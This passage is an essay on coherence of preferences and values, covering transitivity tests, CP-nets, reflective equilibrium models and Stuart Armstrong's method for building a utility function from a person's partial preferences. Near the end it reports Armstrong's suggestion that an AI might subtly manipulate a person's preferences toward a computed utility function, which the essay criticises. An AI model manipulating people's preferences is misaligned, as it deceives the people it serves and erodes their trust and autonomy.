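
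A better test uses the sum of those three proportions. Any strict ranking of A, B and C agrees with at least one and at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". Tom's three proportions must therefore add up to between 1 and 2, however his rankings vary. His sum is exactly 2. Someone who followed the cycle 90% of the time would have a sum of 2.7, which no mixture of rankings could produce.

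Tversky's data satisfy this condition. In *Transitivity of preferences* (2011), Regenwetter and colleagues re-examined his data and data from more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and concluded that there was still no unambiguous evidence of intransitive preferences. Ranyard and Taylor report in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences* that early replications of Tversky's gambling task supported his finding of intransitivity, but later ones cast doubt on it. *Risky decision making* also notes that several recent studies failed to reproduce the pattern he found.

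A person whose preferences are always cyclic can also meet the condition. If she preferred A to B, B to C and C to A on half of all days, and had the reverse preferences on the others, each proportion would be one half. They would add up to 1.5, which the condition allows. The reanalysis therefore shows that variation can explain Tversky's results, but it doesn't prove that everyone's underlying preferences are transitive.

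Many researchers describe this variation with a *random utility model*, which gives each option a stable utility. Each time someone chooses, the model adds a random amount to every option's utility, and she takes the option with the highest total. In a common version, the chance of choosing A over B is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−d)), where d is A's utility minus B's and e is about 2.718. A difference of 1 gives a 73% chance of choosing A, and a difference of 2 gives 88%.

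Random utility models still rule out some inconsistencies. If the noise doesn't depend on which options are available, adding a third option can never make someone more likely to choose A, because whenever A has the highest total of the three, it also has a higher total than either of the others alone. The common version also implies that someone who chooses A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time will choose A over C 88% of the time.

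Noor's forced choices between job applications would not fit that version of the model. It predicts that equal differences in utility produce equal choice rates, but two almost equal differences in her average utilities produced clearly different rates. This is evidence that her apparent mistakes come from conflicting values, and averaging out those mistakes as noise would hide the conflict.

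## Coherence as fit among reasons, principles and judgements

Ruth, a headteacher, has one bursary to award. She ranks Amir first, Beth second and Carl third.

| Applicant | Family income | Marks |
|---|---|---|
| Amir | Low | Good |
| Beth | High | Good |
| Carl | Low | Weak |

She puts Amir above Beth because his family is poorer, and says that only need should count. She puts Beth above Carl because her marks are better, and says that only marks should count.

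Ruth's ranking is complete and transitive, so a utility function represents it and the money pumps for cyclic preferences don't work on her. But her two reasons contradict each other, and neither fits the whole ranking, since Carl would rank above Beth if only need counted, and Amir and Beth would tie if only marks did. Next year she may have to choose between a rich pupil and a poor one with slightly lower marks, and her reasons would then favour different pupils.

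On another view of coherence, a person's values cohere when they support and explain one another. A consistent ranking doesn't guarantee this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes philosopher Philip Pettit's version of the idea, in which people have preferences between properties, such as being poor or having good marks, as well as between options. The properties they see in the options determine which option they prefer. Consistency then also requires a person's preferences between options to agree with her preferences between properties.

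### Preferences with other things equal

A preference between properties usually has an unstated condition. Hansson (2009), in *Pairwise Combinative Preferences*, gives the example of telling his wife that a round table is better than a square one for their living room. He meant only that a round table is better than a square one of similar height, wood, finish and price. Philosophers call this a *ceteris paribus* ("other things being equal") preference.

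Sören Halldén in 1957 and Georg Henrik von Wright in 1963 published the first logics for statements of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) lists von Wright's five principles, which include transitivity and two that deal with the unstated condition. *Expansion* treats a preference for p over q as a preference for p without q over q without p. *Amplification* requires the preference to hold whether an unrelated fact r is true of both sides or false of both.

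Imagine that Ruth would rather her school had a garden than not, and would rather it had no car park than had one. Von Wright's principles commit her to preferring a garden to a car park:

1. By amplification, she prefers a garden without a car park to a garden with one, because she dislikes car parks.
2. By amplification again, she prefers a garden with a car park to a car park alone, because she likes gardens.
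3. By transitivity, she prefers a garden without a car park to a car park without a garden. By expansion, this is a preference for a garden over a car park.

If she denied the conclusion, her general preferences would be inconsistent even though she had never ranked two fully described schools. Amplification works only if r is unrelated; if r were p itself, for example, one comparison would involve a situation in which p was both true and false.

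A definition must also specify what has to stay equal. In *Everything else being equal* (2009), Johan van Benthem, Patrick Girard and Olivier Roy distinguish "other things being equal" from "other things being normal". Someone who prefers red wine to white need not prefer poisoned red wine to safe white. The first reading excludes this comparison because the wines differ in more than colour, and the second excludes it because poison is abnormal. In the logic for the first reading, the user supplies a list of facts, and the preference applies only to comparisons between situations that agree on all of them. The logic doesn't determine which facts belong on the list.

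Ruth can now replace her two reasons with weaker ones that don't contradict each other. Other things being equal, she prefers a poor pupil to a rich one, and a pupil with good marks to one with weak marks. The first preference puts Amir above Beth, and the second puts him above Carl. Neither applies to Beth and Carl, who differ in both income and marks. The weaker reasons are consistent because they don't rank this pair, which is the hardest to compare.

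### Conditional preference networks

A person's preference about one feature of an outcome often depends on other features. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011) represents such preferences with a *conditional preference network*, or CP-net. This is a diagram in which each feature is a point, and an arrow from one feature to another means that the person's preference about the second depends on the first. A table for each feature lists her preferences in every relevant case.

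In one of their examples, a diner prefers fish soup to vegetable soup whatever the wine. She prefers white wine with fish soup and red wine with vegetable soup, so an arrow runs from soup to wine. Applying each preference with the other feature held fixed gives a complete ranking:

fish soup, white wine ≻ fish soup, red wine ≻ vegetable soup, red wine ≻ vegetable soup, white wine

Boutilier and colleagues prove that at least one ranking satisfies any CP-net whose arrows form no loop and whose tables contain no ties. Without a loop, at least one feature has no arrow pointing to it, and they rank outcomes by that feature first. Once that feature's value is fixed, the remaining features form a smaller network that also has no loop, so the same step can be repeated until no features are left.

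A loop in the network can produce a contradiction. Someone might want her jacket to match her trousers but her trousers to contrast with her jacket. If both come in black and white, she prefers all black to a white jacket with black trousers, that outfit to all white, all white to a black jacket with white trousers, and that outfit to all black. If she wanted each to match the other, the network would still contain a loop, but her preferences would be consistent.

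A network without a loop can also fail if it allows ties. Suppose a diner doesn't care which soup she has as long as the wine goes with it. She prefers white wine with fish soup and red wine with vegetable soup, and with either wine held fixed, she is indifferent between the soups. Fish soup with white wine then ranks above fish soup with red, which ties with vegetable soup with red, which ranks above vegetable soup with white, which ties with fish soup with white. No ranking satisfies all of this, although her wishes are sensible. Boutilier and colleagues suggest treating soup and wine as a single feature in such cases. Failing the test may therefore mean that someone described her preferences badly, not that they are incoherent.

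Users of CP-nets don't have to state weights, but the arrows have much the same effect. Because the arrow runs from soup to wine, the diner who prefers fish soup ranks it with the wrong wine above vegetable soup with the right wine, even though she never said that soup mattered more than wine.

A network without loops or ties always has a unique best outcome, which a computer can find by following the arrows and choosing the preferred value of each feature in turn. But more than one full ranking may fit the network. In a longer version of the dinner example, the diner prefers meat to fish as a main course, and wants fish soup before meat and vegetable soup before fish. Her best dinner is fish soup, white wine and meat. Two rankings satisfy her preferences, because her preferences don't determine whether a dinner of vegetable soup, white wine and meat is better than one of vegetable soup,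 red wine and fish.

### Rankings derived from reasons

In 2013, Franz Dietrich and Christian List proposed a model in which a person's ranking comes from the properties that she treats as reasons. Let M be the set of properties that currently motivate her, and let Sₓ be the properties in M that option x has. A *weighing relation* ≥ compares sets of properties. She then ranks the options by the rule

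x ≽ y in state M if and only if Sₓ ≥ Sᵧ.

M can change from one occasion to another, but the weighing relation stays the same.

Suppose Ruth's weighing relation ranks low income together with good marks first, then good marks alone, then low income alone, and finally neither. If both properties motivate her, she ranks Amir above Beth and Beth above Carl. If only income motivates her, Amir and Carl tie for first place. If only marks do, Amir and Beth tie. So her ranking has a coherent basis that she didn't mention, which is to put marks first and use low income to break ties. Her explanations may just describe what she noticed in each comparison, since Amir and Beth have equally good marks and differ only in income.

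In this model, two options with the same motivating properties must tie, and if Ruth starts to care about a property that neither of two pupils has, her preference between those two can't change. But within a single state, if no two options have the same set of motivating properties, each possible ranking of them fits some weighing relation. An observer who knows only Ruth's ranking therefore can't work out her reasons without other evidence, such as what she says about them.

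Other logicians have built similar models with two layers, one for reasons and one for the preferences they produce. In an example from *Preference Logic*, Alice is choosing a house and cares first about cost, then quality, then neighbourhood. If two houses fit her budget and are of low quality, she prefers the one in the better neighbourhood. Daniel Osherson and Scott Weinstein's model gives each reason its own utility scale, such as one for safety and one for cost when someone is deciding whether to install a fire alarm. These models represent the priorities or weights a person already has, but don't determine what those priorities or weights should be.

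Dietrich and List's conditions also do not restrict what can count as a reason. A headteacher who is motivated only by whether a pupil is white can satisfy all of them. Dietrich and List distinguish *structural* rationality, which concerns how preferences fit together, from *substantive* rationality, which concerns whether they are worth having.

### Whether reasons add anything to preferences

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that preferences miss the content of human values. "Preference" is a thin concept, which conveys only that one option is better than another or that someone would choose it. Health, beauty and humour are thick concepts, which describe something as well as evaluate it. A system given only Ruth's ranking of Amir above Beth has little basis for predicting how she would want it to treat a kind of applicant she has never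 considered.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to including values such as honesty and helpfulness as features in a utility function. They argue that this still assumes people can always trade one value off against another, and that it leaves out their reasons for the trade-offs they make. It also makes the values look simpler than they are. To judge whether an action is helpful, for example, someone has to work out what the other person is trying to achieve and whether the action brings it closer.

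They propose a three-stage model of human decisions. A person first *evaluates* the options separately by each of her values, then *commensurates* the results, combining them into an overall ranking as far as she can, and finally *decides*. In one of their examples, a person chooses between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. She might easily compare the two countries on freedom and on security, and still have a preferential gap overall.

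A decision theorist can reply that reasons matter to choice only through the preferences they produce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the philosopher Daniel Hausman's account of economics, on which preferences are always total, meaning that they already take every relevant consideration into account. If two headteachers had the same preferences between all possible applicants, they would choose the same pupil every time, even if they explained their choices differently. Any difference in their reasons that could affect a choice would also be a difference in their preferences.

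This reply is correct if the preferences cover every possible option, but nobody has a ranking of everything that could ever be on a menu. Ines and Tomas ranked the canteen's four dishes identically, and their different reasons became visible when the canteen added a beef stew. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that a list of comparisons between whole possible histories of the world would take up an enormous amount of space and give little guidance in a new situation. In practice, people and AI systems have to extend a few comparisons to new cases, and they need reasons to do this.

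Reasons also matter when someone wants to correct her values. Under a theory that covers only rankings, nothing is wrong with Ruth's, but she still has to give up at least one of the two principles she stated.

### Coherence as constraint satisfaction

Paul Thagard and Karsten Verbeurgt turned this kind of correction into a mathematical problem in 1998. Their theory starts with a set of elements, such as beliefs, principles or judgements. A positive constraint links two elements that support each other, and a person satisfies it by accepting both or rejecting both. A negative constraint links two elements that conflict, and a person satisfies it by accepting one and rejecting the other. Each constraint has a weight, and the most coherent way to divide the elements into accepted and rejected maximises the total weight of the satisfied constraints.

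Ruth's problem could have four elements:

- N: Only need should count.
- T: Marks should come first, and need should break ties.
- J₁: Amir should rank above Beth.
- J₂: Beth should rank above Carl.

T supports both judgements. N supports J₁ but conflicts with J₂ and with T. This makes three positive and two negative constraints, each with a weight of 1. Ruth can't satisfy all five, because T and N both support J₁ but conflict with each other. Of the 16 possible divisions, four share the highest score.

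| Accepted | Rejected | Score | Score with 0.5 added for each accepted judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| T, J₁, J₂ | N | 4 | 5 |
| N, J₁ | T, J₂ | 4 | 4.5 |
| T, J₂ | N, J₁ | 4 | 4.5 |
| N | T, J₁, J₂ | 4 | 4 |

Swapping everything Ruth accepts with everything she rejects doesn't change her score, because each constraint depends only on whether two elements are on the same side. The best solution therefore can't be unique unless something favours particular elements. Thagard's theory deals with this by giving priority to some elements, such as observations in science. In the last column of the table, Ruth's judgements have this priority, and the best solution is then to accept both of them and reject N.

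Small changes to the weights can reverse this result. If the link between N and J₁ had a weight of 2, the two middle rows would tie for first place with 5.5, and the first row would still score 5. Ruth would then have to give up one of her judgements. The theory finds the best solution for whatever weights someone supplies.

Even with the weights fixed, the best solution may be hard to find. A hundred elements can be divided in more than 10³⁰ ways. Thagard and Verbeurgt proved that the problem is NP-hard, so any method guaranteed to solve every case quickly would also yield fast solutions to many other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. They describe several approximate methods, one of which always reaches at least 87.8% of the highest possible score.

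According to *Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems* (2023), Yilmaz and colleagues used Thagard's theory in 2016 to balance several moral principles when designing an artificial ethical adviser. They presented this as a way to model reflective equilibrium, the best-known philosophical method for making principles and judgements fit together.

### A formal model of reflective equilibrium

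Nelson Goodman first proposed the method as a way to justify rules of inference. John Rawls later named it "reflective equilibrium" and brought it into ethics, as Beisbart and Brun (2024) recount in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?* A person starts with her existing views on a subject and looks for a few principles that systematise them. Where the views and principles conflict, she adjusts one or the other until they fit.

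Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) object in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* that models like Yilmaz's don't capture this process, because they don't separate a person's views from the principles meant to systematise them. Their model has a set of *commitments*, the sentences a person accepts, and a *theory*, a consistent set of principles. The same sentence can belong to both.

Their main examples use seven sentences with no particular content, but the logical relations between the sentences fit a case like Ruth's. In her case, two are principles, one that a pupil deserves a bursary if and only if the family is poor, and the other that a pupil deserves one if and only if the marks are good. The other five are judgements that a particular pupil deserves a bursary.

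| Pupil | Family income | Marks | By the need principle | By the marks principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim | Low | Unknown | Yes | No answer |
| Lou | Low | Weak | Yes | No |
| Mia | Low | Good | Yes | Yes |
| Ned | High | Good | No | Yes |
| Ola | Unknown | Good | No answer | Yes |

The model gives Ruth three scores. Each equals 1 − *x*², where *x* measures a different shortcoming.

- *Account* measures how well the theory matches her commitments. She gets a penalty of 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 for each of its consequences that she has no view on. Here *x* is the total penalty divided by 7, the number of sentences.
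- *Systematicity* rewards theories that imply a lot from a few principles. Here *x* is the number of principles minus one, divided by the number of sentences the theory implies, counting the principles themselves.
- *Faithfulness* measures how much she has kept of what she first believed. Here *x* is the number of original commitments she has denied or dropped, divided by 7. New commitments cost nothing.

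In the main examples, the overall score is 0.35 × account + 0.55 × systematicity + 0.10 × faithfulness. Ruth first chooses the theory with the highest overall score given her current commitments. She then chooses the commitments that score highest with that theory, and repeats both steps until neither changes.

Suppose she starts out accepting the marks principle and judging that Kim, Lou and Mia deserve bursaries. These commitments are inconsistent because the marks principle rules out Lou. The best theory for them is the need principle alone, with an overall score of about 0.982. She then gives up the marks principle and accepts everything that the need principle implies, including that Ned doesn't deserve a bursary. Account rises to 1, faithfulness falls slightly, and the overall score rises to about 0.998. Neither step of the procedure can now improve the score. Her commitments are no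 longer contradictory, and she has kept all three of her original judgements about pupils.

It can also make someone give up views that were consistent. Suppose Ruth first thinks that all five pupils deserve bursaries. Two theories then tie for best: the marks principle with a separate principle for Kim, and the need principle with a separate principle for Ola. The procedure picks one at random. In the run that Beisbart and colleagues describe, it picks the first, so Ruth decides that Lou doesn't deserve a bursary. Next she drops Kim's separate principle to make the theory simpler, which raises the overall score by 0.004. Finally, she stops believing that Kim deserves a bursary, which raises the score by another 0.001. If the procedure had picked the second theory, she would have ended up with the need principle and turned down Ned.

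Because the margins are so narrow, the weights matter. If faithfulness had a weight of 0.12 and systematicity 0.53, Ruth would keep Kim's bursary as an exception to the marks principle. Beisbart and colleagues found that their four main examples give the same results across a range of weights, but they leave open who should set them. The method might require particular weights, the right weights might depend on the subject, or each person might choose her own, though they note that this last option would make the method's results seem rather arbitrary. The common objection that reflective equilibrium is too conservative also depends on the weights, since a higher weight on faithfulness makes people change their minds less.

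They prove that the procedure never lowers the overall score and always ends. It doesn't always find the best possible result, because each step changes only the theory or only the commitments. In 500 simulations with random starting commitments, 95% ended at a best possible state. About 71% reached what the model counts as full reflective equilibrium, a best possible state in which the theory implies all of the person's commitments and nothing else. In another 500 runs, which used the four main examples with random weights, 88% ended at a best possible state and about 57% reached full equilibrium. All of these runs used the same seven sentences, so the figures don't show how the method would work on a whole person's values.

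The problem of multiple solutions is larger for groups. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) models communities in which every member is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. Even with many restrictions on how members deliberated, communities found it surprisingly hard to settle on a small number of equilibria.

A repugnant set of values can get a perfect score. If a headteacher starts with the principle that only white pupils deserve bursaries, and accepts everything that follows from it, that principle accounts for all her commitments. She scores 1 on all three measures, and the procedure does not change any of her commitments.

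Many philosophers favour *wide* reflective equilibrium, in which scientific and philosophical background theories also have to fit. This would help if the headteacher's principle depended on false claims about biology, but it may not if she simply cares more about white children.

Evidence can check beliefs about the world in a way that coherence does not. *Understanding* (2026), which draws on the philosopher Catherine Elgin, calls a coherent account a delusion if no examples connect it to the world. Philosophers disagree about whether values have a similar check. Followers of David Hume hold that a preference which doesn't depend on other preferences can be rationally criticised only if it is inconsistent with other preferences. For them, the headteacher's perfect score is no fault in the model, because being coherent is different from being good. Anyone who wants coherence to justify values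 needs to give some judgements, such as the judgement that race has no bearing on what a child deserves, more weight than others. The faithfulness score can't do this, because it protects whatever a person believed at the start.

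## Building one utility function from a person's conflicting preferences

The models described so far test or repair something a person already has, such as a ranking, a record of purchases or a set of judgements. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, thinks that a person's preferences contradict one another, cover few situations and shift with the wording of a question. On this view, a person has no coherent set of values to discover, so someone has to construct one.

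### Why behaviour is not enough

Joe eats in a cafeteria that puts either the cake or the fruit at the front of the counter, and he always takes whichever is at the front. An observer who knows this can predict Joe's choice each day but can't tell whether he wants cake or fruit.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this. They divide any explanation of behaviour into a *reward function* R and a *planner* p. The reward function represents what a person wants by giving each action in each situation a number from −1 to 1. The planner turns reward functions into *policies*, and a policy is a rule for what the person does in every situation. The planner includes all of the person's skill, biases and bad habits. An explanation fits a person with policy π if p(R) = π.

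They prove that for every policy π and every reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner that produces π whatever the reward function is will always fit. So even knowing what Joe would do in every possible situation doesn't rule out any reward function. Three of the pairs of planner and reward function that fit his behavior are especially simple.

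| Explanation | How Joe chooses | Rewards when cake is at the front | Rewards when fruit is at the front |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Takes the highest reward | Cake 1, fruit 0 | Cake 0, fruit 1 |
| Anti-rational | Takes the lowest reward | Cake −1, fruit 0 | Cake 0, fruit −1 |
| No goals | Takes what is at the front, whatever the rewards | Cake 0, fruit 0 | Cake 0, fruit 0 |

Most people would reject all three and suppose that Joe prefers one of the two foods but lets the display distract him. That explanation also fits, whichever food he prefers.

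In physics, it makes no practical difference which of two theories someone uses if their predictions always agree. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* argues that the choice does matter for theories about a person's preferences, even when they predict the same behavior. Someone who wants to help Joe should leave him alone if he is rational and stop him if he is anti-rational, but needn't bother if he has no goals.

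When several explanations fit, scientists usually favour simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. Running a planner on its reward function produces the policy, so no explanation that fits Joe can be much shorter than a description of what he does. The three explanations in the table are only a few lines longer than that description, so they are among the simplest available.

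Simplicity also does not distinguish what Joe wants from its exact opposite. If we take any explanation that fits him, reverse the sign of every reward, and have the planner reverse the signs back before it chooses, the new explanation fits him equally well and is barely longer. Both results assume a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could give any explanation a one-character name.

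Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation most people would find sensible is more complex than the three in the table, because it would have to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures, and may vary from day to day in the same person. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this conjecture but do not prove it, and the result about opposites does not depend on it.

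People nevertheless work out what their friends want, and often agree about it. They must therefore share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and these assumptions did not come from observing behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call them *normative assumptions*.

One such assumption is that the process behind a choice is evidence about what the person wants. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, which only four tens would beat, but Bob has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that he holds the tens. If Alice were a computer program, we could look at the code to see which was true. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the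 cards and call if it was above a half, while the other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below a half. But this method works only if the variable labelled "chance of winning" is her estimate of that chance, and the variables in a human brain have no labels.

### The inner rational agent

Many behavioural economists make a different normative assumption, that Joe already has consistent preferences but flaws in his attention, knowledge, reasoning or self-control prevent him from acting on them. They then try to work out what he would have chosen without those flaws, a process Daniel Hausman calls *preference purification*.

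For example, Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker consider a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once answered a survey about risky treatments, but the answers violate expected utility theory. Bleichrodt and colleagues propose fitting prospect theory to the answers, then removing the parts of the model that represent distorted probabilities and a special dislike of losses. This leaves an ordinary expected utility function, which the doctor uses to choose the treatment.

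In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object that this pictures a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Nobody has explained how the inner agent reasons or why its preferences would be consistent. They cite an experiment in which students choosing between a mug and money typically valued the mug at $3.12, while students who already owned the mug typically wanted $7.12 for it. The difference looks irrational, but we can't tell from it whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 is too high.

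They accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. For example, a household makes a mistake when it pays more than it needs to for identical electricity, because price ranks the tariffs objectively. There is no such objective ranking for the mug, or for cake and fruit.

Joe's cafeteria comes from Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler's work on "nudges", which steer people's choices by changing how options are presented. Infante and colleagues imagine giving Joe perfect attention, complete information, unlimited reasoning power and total self-control, without changing anything else about him. They call this version of Joe "SuperReasoner" and ask whether he would still take whatever is at the front.

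SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. If those facts don't determine which is better overall, he has a preferential gap, and he still feels Joe's inclination towards the food at the front. He breaks no rule of reasoning by following it. If rationality did require complete preferences, he would have to fill the gap, but he could fill it either way, so his decision would be arbitrary and would not reveal a preference Joe already had.

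The argument is strongest when a person's reasons don't settle the choice. If SuperReasoner's knowledge did settle it in favour of fruit, his self-control would let him take the fruit from the back of the counter, and it would make sense to call Joe's choice of cake a mistake. Purification therefore works only where a person's reasons settle the choice, but its defenders need it to work in other cases too.

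Thoma (2020) calls the critique powerful, but not everyone accepts that purification needs an inner agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* separates structural rationality from *procedural* rationality, which concerns how someone reasons. If purified preferences only have to fit together, there is no need to suppose that a flawless reasoner inside Joe produces them. But consistency doesn't by itself determine which of the many consistent sets of preferences is Joe's.

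### From partial preferences to a utility function

In the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), Armstrong discusses his proposal to build such a set on purpose. An AI would do most of the work of inferring what a person prefers, while its designers would supply the assumptions, definitions and method for combining the results.

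Armstrong builds the utility function from *partial preferences*. People think about the world with small mental models that leave most things out. A partial preference compares situations in such a model along one dimension and holds the rest fixed, as when someone wishes she were rich rather than poor. Its weight represents how strongly she feels. Partial preferences resemble von Wright's "other things being equal" preferences, but Armstrong identifies them with events in a person's head. This avoids the theorem about planners and rewards, which concerns only behaviour. Armstrong acknowledges that treating these mental comparisons as the person's preferences is itself a normative assumption.

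At any moment, a person has very few such comparisons in mind. Armstrong therefore includes those she would make if something briefly raised the subject, such as a friend's question or a news item. He calls these prompts *one-step hypotheticals*. They have to be short, and only her first reaction counts, because a long conversation could lead her to accept almost anything. The AI would estimate her reactions to a vast number of prompts without presenting them to her. Some reactions will conflict, because different wordings bring different mental models to mind. When a reader asked whether the prompts would reveal hidden preferences or make the person invent new ones, Armstrong answered that they would do a bit of both.

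The AI also has to work out what the symbols in her mental models refer to. Armstrong decides this by checking what the symbols predict, so a pattern in her brain stands for wealth if it reliably tracks how rich she is in ordinary life. In unfamiliar situations, he would rely on the ideas she associates with a concept. For example, someone who prefers "natural" food may assume that it is healthy, traditional and non-polluting, and those descriptions are easier than "natural" to apply to a food that nobody has invented yet.

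These associations can decide difficult cases. In *Full toy model for preference learning*, Armstrong's worked example, a robot sorts blue eggs from red cubes and then meets a purple icosahedron, a fairly round solid with twenty flat faces. Its colour is exactly halfway between red and blue, so the robot uses its next strongest association, which is with sharp edges, and treats the object as closer to a cube. A robot with different associations might treat it as closer to an egg.

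Next, the AI groups similar partial preferences together and extends each group to every possible world. A fear of muggers might become a dislike of violence and theft anywhere. In 2019, Armstrong thought standard machine learning could probably do this. He returned to the problem in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), where he argues that an AI's goals have to change along with its model of the world. The model changes as the AI becomes more capable, and he expects disaster if the goals keep their original, naive definitions.

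The AI then puts the extended preferences on a common scale, multiplies each by its weight and adds them up. Armstrong expects the sum to produce compromises, because a person's preferences are rarely complete opposites. For instance, someone with both altruistic and violent impulses could do charity work and play aggressive computer games.

He gives separate treatment to *identity preferences*, which are about the kind of person one is. For example, someone may want to understand black holes herself, which is separate from wanting humanity to understand them. These preferences seem more fragile than others, so he suggests combining them with a smoothed minimum, a formula whose result stays close to the lowest score. Suppose one life scores 9 for being a loyal friend and 1 for being a skilled musician, and another scores 5 and 4. Adding the scores favours the first life by 10 to 9, but taking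 the minimum favours the second by 4 to 1.

*Meta-preferences* are preferences about which preferences to have, such as wanting to be more generous. They raise or lower the weights of the preferences they refer to, and each may refer only to preferences below it in a fixed order. According to the summary in *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's Research Agenda v0.9*, the AI sorts preferences by level and combines them from the top down, updating its procedure after each level. Higher-level preferences don't automatically override lower ones, so a vague wish to follow some formal standard of behaviour need not overrule a strong love for a particular person.

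A meta-preference can reduce another preference's weight to zero but cannot make it negative. Someone who says "I don't want to care about my weight" is rejecting her desire to be thin, but she is not expressing a desire to be fat.

### A worked example

Elif has a free summer and can sail across an ocean, walk in the hills or stay at home. Suppose an AI has found two relevant preferences and extended them to all three options.

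| Option | Adventure | Comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Sail | 10 | 0 |
| Walk | 5 | 7 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 8 |

Each preference has a weight of 6. The raw scores are on different scales, and the scale of a utility function is arbitrary, so the AI has to choose a scale for each preference. One method, *min-max*, divides each preference's scores by the difference between its best and worst scores, which is 10 for adventure and 8 for comfort. Walking, the compromise, then gets the highest total, 6 × 5/10 + 6 × 7/8 = 8.25, while sailing and staying at home get 6 each.

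Elif also wishes she cared less about comfort. This meta-preference has a weight of 3 and lowers the weight of comfort from 6 to 3. Sailing still scores 6, but walking falls to 5.63 and staying at home to 3, so she should sail.

Another method, *mean-max*, divides by the distance between a preference's average score and its best score. Both averages are 5, so the distances are 5 for adventure and 3 for comfort.

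| Option | Min-max, without the meta-preference | Min-max, with it | Mean-max, with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sail | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Walk | 8.25 | 5.63 | 13 |
| Stay at home | 6 | 3 | 8 |

With mean-max, Elif should walk after all. Two of her three options are comfortable, so the average comfort of all three is close to the maximum, and dividing by this small difference gives comfort more weight.

*Normalising utility as willingness to pay* gives an intuitive interpretation of these methods. For an agent that cares only about adventure, min-max measures how much utility it would give up to take control of Elif's summer from an enemy who wants her to have as little adventure as possible. Mean-max measures how much it would give up to take control from someone choosing at random. A third method scales all preferences to have the same variance, a measure of how widely the scores spread. *Statistical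 normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* argues that this is the most plausible way to give different people or moral theories an equal say. In Elif's case, this method favours sailing, which scores 14.7 to walking's 13.2.

Armstrong long favoured mean-max, but in *Best utility normalisation method to date?* he acknowledges that "choosing at random" is not well defined. Suppose Elif learns of a second boat, identical to the first. A random chooser would now sail half the time instead of a third of the time. The average score rises for adventure and falls for comfort, so mean-max now gives sailing 16 and walking 12.9. This changes Elif's best option, even though the second boat makes no difference to her. Min-max has the clear advantage of ignoring duplicates, but it lets the worst possible outcome affect the scale even if nobody would choose it.

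The AI could avoid these methods by asking Elif how much comfort she would give up for more adventure. Armstrong allows this, and wants a person's own exchange rates to take priority when she has them. But Elif's answer may depend on how the AI words the question, and someone like Noor, who can't compare music with service, may have no answer.

### Why the result should be a utility function

Armstrong wants to turn a person's preferences into a utility function because he expects the result to be stable, though he doesn't think people's preferences look anything like one. An AI that can modify itself, or a person with access to powerful technology, may change their own preferences, and he thinks preferences that don't fit a utility function are much more likely to drift. He argues that it is better to start with an adequate utility function than to let contradictory preferences change until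 they happen to settle. Utility functions are also easier to transfer from one agent or situation to another.

The argument about stability relies on the same unmeasured pressure towards coherence as Omohundro's and Yudkowsky's predictions do. If some preferential gaps can be stable, as Petersen's rule suggests, the AI could leave some of Elif's options unranked and would need fewer arbitrary decisions about scale. Armstrong is unsure whether the AI needs to make partial preferences complete before combining them.

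### Meta-preferences that refer to themselves

The rule that a meta-preference can refer only to preferences below it excludes some meta-preferences that people could have. Suppose Elif thinks that she should ignore all simple principles. This is itself a simple principle, so if she follows it, she should ignore it. If she ignores it, she has no reason to ignore simple principles, including this one, so it applies again.

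Armstrong's earlier version of the method could handle two meta-preferences that oppose each other. The AI puts them in every order, lets each one adjust only those that come after it, and averages the results. Suppose that Elif's wish to be spontaneous has a weight of 4, her wish to be disciplined has a weight of 2, and each rejects the other completely. If spontaneity comes first, it keeps its 4 and reduces discipline to 0. If discipline comes first, it keeps its 2 and reduces spontaneity to 2. The averages are 3 for spontaneity and 1 for discipline. The method avoids a paradox by not allowing any value to endorse or reject itself, so it doesn't cover Elif's view of simple principles.

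Armstrong worries most about a more ordinary problem, which is that people dislike being told what they want. If an AI announced that it had computed Elif's true preferences, she might reject them, or any other answer, for that reason alone. He suggests involving people in the construction so that they are more willing to accept the result. He also suggests that designers who were confident that the utility function was safe might want the AI to subtly manipulate her preferences towards it. One reader replied that people who discovered the manipulation would trust the AI less and rebel more. Such manipulation would also undermine the restriction to one-step hypotheticals, which was meant to stop the AI from influencing the preferences it was measuring.

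### Whether an adequate result is enough

Wei Dai, who writes about AI alignment, objected to the step that extends partial preferences to all possible worlds. Dai values positive conscious experiences, but can't tell whether an arbitrary physical system is having one. More examples of Dai's preferences would not answer that question. People try to answer it through philosophy, and an AI might have to as well, but Dai pointed out that we don't understand well what we are doing when we do philosophy. Armstrong agreed that standard machine learning could not yet do this. He assigned the problem to the earlier step of working out what symbols refer to, but it is just as difficult there.

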